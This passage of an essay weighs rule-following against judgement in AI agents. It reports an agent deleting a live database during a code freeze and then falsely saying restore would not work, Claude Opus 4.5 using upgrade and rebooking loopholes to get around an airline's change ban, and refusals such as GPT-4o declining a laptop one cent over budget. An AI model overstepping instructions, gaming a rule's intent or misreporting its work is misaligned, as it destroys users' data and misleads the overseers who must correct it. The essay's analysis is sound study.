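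1. Separate the user's underlying goal from the explicit rule.
2. Classify the rule as a hard constraint, for reasons such as safety or law, or as a soft guideline, such as a budget.
3. Compare the harm from following the rule with the harm from breaking it.
4. Decide, and justify the decision.

In one scenario, a laptop for a new employee costs $1,501.50 and the budget is $1,500. With no special prompt, GPT-4o refused to buy it. When prompted with the four steps, it classified the budget as a soft guideline and bought the laptop.

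The model gave the answer Khan wanted in 19 of 20 scenarios with the four steps, 16 with no special prompt, and 15 when told only to think step by step. Even if the four-step prompt had lost none of the plain prompt's correct answers, chance alone would produce a difference as large as this three-scenario lead about one time in four. Khan also wrote the answer key without asking a group of participants what they would do.

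The model's one miss illustrates the problem with that key. A user asks a home assistant to disable a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. In Khan's key, the correct answer was to comply. The model treated the safety rule as a hard constraint and refused, and Khan then praised the refusal as the more desirable behaviour. If the refusal was right, the key was wrong here and may contain other errors.

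The prompt also depends heavily on the second step. If the model mislabels a legal limit as a soft guideline, it will go on to weigh whether to break the law. Cruise's robotaxi had a similar weakness. It mislabeled a collision as a "side impact" and so pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

### The airline ticket

A model can also get around a rule without breaking its wording. In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported how it behaved in the airline part of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The airline's policy prohibited changes to flights booked in basic economy, the cheapest class, so the correct response in the test was to refuse such requests.

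Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* shows some of the model's reasoning about a customer who wanted to postpone their flights by two days. The policy let all passengers, including those in basic economy, change cabin, and it let passengers in higher cabins change their flights. The model therefore proposed upgrading the ticket first and then moving the flights. The test scored this proposal as a failure, although it would have let the customer travel on the new date for a higher price.

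Anthropic's announcement called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", though it added that in other contexts a clever path around a constraint could count as gaming the rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), its technical report on the model, is more critical and describes the upgrade as one of two loopholes that conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. The other was to cancel the booking and make a new one, on the grounds that this was not a "modification". Sometimes the model also planned to move the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards, which makes the upgrade harder to defend as a real purchase.

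Sympathy for the customer seems to have played a part. One customer needed to travel after a death in the family, and the model's reasoning described the case as heartbreaking. A customer who invented such a story might have received the same help.

Anthropic also corrected several faults in the airline test, including its handling of the loopholes, and Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1 to 87.8 per cent. An older model, Claude Opus 4.1, gained almost as much, from 63 to 77.9, so a large part of the rise probably came from corrections unrelated to the loopholes. Faults of this kind are common. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in an earlier version of the test. A model may fail one of those tasks only because the test's author did not think of its answer.

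Whether the answer was right depends on what the airline wanted. The upgrade served the airline's purpose if it sold inflexible tickets only to collect more money from people who later changed their plans, but defeated the rule if the airline wanted those seats to stay filled. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, considers the behaviour aligned, with a caveat about explicit instructions. When he put the case to several models, Opus 4.5 leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline.

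The airline could have made its policy clear in one sentence. When Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it ruled out any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. An agent that finds such a gap could therefore report it to the company and ask for clarification, which would be more useful than exploiting or ignoring it.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent broke a clear rule. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing an agent from Replit. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he had told it not to change any code without permission. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives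 and over 1,190 companies.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this unacceptable. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked after database queries came back empty. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible but false explanation of its behaviour.

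Nobody was in danger, and acting without waiting for Lemkin's answer would have saved some time at most. It also risked losing months of work, so departing from the instruction would have been wrong even if the agent had been fairly sure that its command was safe.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the function for restoring earlier data would not work in this case, but he recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, the data could have been lost permanently. Any plan in which an agent asks a human for help has this problem, because the human often has to rely on the agent's description of what went wrong. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent said.

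Replit responded with measures that do not depend on better judgement by the agent. Masad announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, improvements to the restore function, and a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change anything. The separation is the strongest measure because it limits the damage even if the agent ignores an instruction again.

### What developers ask of their models

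Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain why Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules. They argue that a capable model, like an experienced professional, should not need a rigid checklist, and that a narrow rule may teach a model something broader than intended. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this does not help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

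Askell and colleagues still want firm rules where errors would be severe, where the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or where flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model. A short list of hard constraints, such as never giving serious help to people trying to make weapons capable of mass casualties, has no exceptions. They accept that following these constraints will occasionally be a mistake.

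Company rules fall between these extremes. The model should follow an unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. One example is an airline that tells its agent not to discuss the weather, perhaps so that customers do not take its remarks as a forecast of delays. In cases the company did not anticipate, the model should work out what the company would most plausibly want. Some duties to users override the company's instructions, such as the duty to refer people to emergency services by default when a life is at risk.

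Askell and colleagues advise models to prefer caution in new or unclear situations, even if the expected result is somewhat worse, which they summarise as "If in doubt, don't". Suppose one action is certain to bring a benefit of 10, while another is equally likely to bring 30 or −8. The second has the higher average, 11, but a model that follows this advice would take the first.

The model should raise a concern, ask for clarification or decline before it considers anything more drastic. It should do so early where it can, since abandoning a task halfway may do more harm than finishing it or never starting. Similarly, a surgeon who has doubts about an operation should decline to perform it rather than stop partway through.

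This guidance works well for the database, where doing nothing was safe. It is less useful when doing nothing is dangerous, as it was for the crew of United 232. Askell and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they write that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and when they count needless questions during simple tasks as a fault. But they leave the hard part, judging whether doing nothing is safe, to the model.

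OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) starts from a ranking of instructions called the chain of command. Under it, the model should obey users and the developers who build products on it, except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. To limit the effect of mistakes, the model should control side effects, express uncertainty, stay within bounds and give users the information they need to decide for themselves.

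OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when instructions conflict, the model should prioritize both the letter and the spirit of the one with more authority. Where instructions leave gaps, an agent is expected to fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its real-world effects.

Anthropic puts more weight on the model's judgement, and OpenAI on who has the authority to decide, but the two approaches lead to similar answers in these cases. Both would have ruled out deleting the database. In the airline task, both suggest that the agent should respect the purpose of the company's rule, if it can tell what that purpose is. Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes, and Askell and colleagues say that training is imperfect and the model may not turn out as they intend.

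### The case for rigidity

A company may have good reasons to prefer an agent that refuses the flour. The simplest is that its decisions are predictable, so customers know what to expect and staff can plan around them. An auditor can also check whether the agent followed a rule much more easily than whether it judged well. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that rigid compliance may be better when exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people.

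Manipulation is a stronger reason. The scenario in the exceptions study established that the customer's shirt arrived torn, but a working agent usually has only the customer's word for it.

If 90 requests in a month are honest and 10 are false, exceptions are worthwhile as long as the loss from granting a false request is less than nine times the benefit of granting an honest one. If word spreads about which story works and false requests rise to 400, the loss must be less than about a quarter of the benefit, so a flexible policy that was worthwhile before may no longer be. Askell and colleagues suggest a related exercise, in which the model imagines a thousand different people sending the same message and chooses the best response to all of them.

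For their hard constraints, they go further and say that a persuasive argument for breaking one should make the model more suspicious. This protects against clever people with bad intentions, but it also means the model ignores the rare argument that is correct.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistake. Suppose 10,000 customers make similar requests, and any one answer has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. If separate people decide independently, about 100 answers will be harmful, and the total will rarely be far from that. If 10,000 copies of one model all reason alike, the average is still 100, but in the extreme case it comes from a 1 per cent chance that every answer is harmful. In general, for n answers with a chance e of harm, the variance of the total is

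- n·e·(1−e) if the errors are independent
- n²·e·(1−e) if all the answers are right or wrong together

With these numbers, the standard deviation rises from about 10 harmful answers to about 995. An employee who misreads a ticket policy affects the customers at one desk, while a model can apply the same misreading to customers across the whole airline overnight.

But copies repeat a bad refusal as reliably as a bad exception, so this argument does not favour rigidity as such. In the San Francisco blackout, hundreds of Waymo cars followed the same cautious rule and overwhelmed the people meant to answer their requests. Copies also make mistakes easier to correct. Anthropic removed the airline loopholes by changing the wording of one policy, whereas an airline would have to retrain its staff one by one.

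The argument does support a limit on exceptions that nobody can undo. An agent could wrongly spend an extra cent on flour thousands of times before the total mattered, and someone would probably notice first. A company could let its agent make small, reversible exceptions and require it to log each one with its reasons, much as American pilots may break flight rules in an emergency but must report it if asked. But even one mistake is too many when the action is something like deleting a live database, so the agent should be unable to do so without a person's approval.
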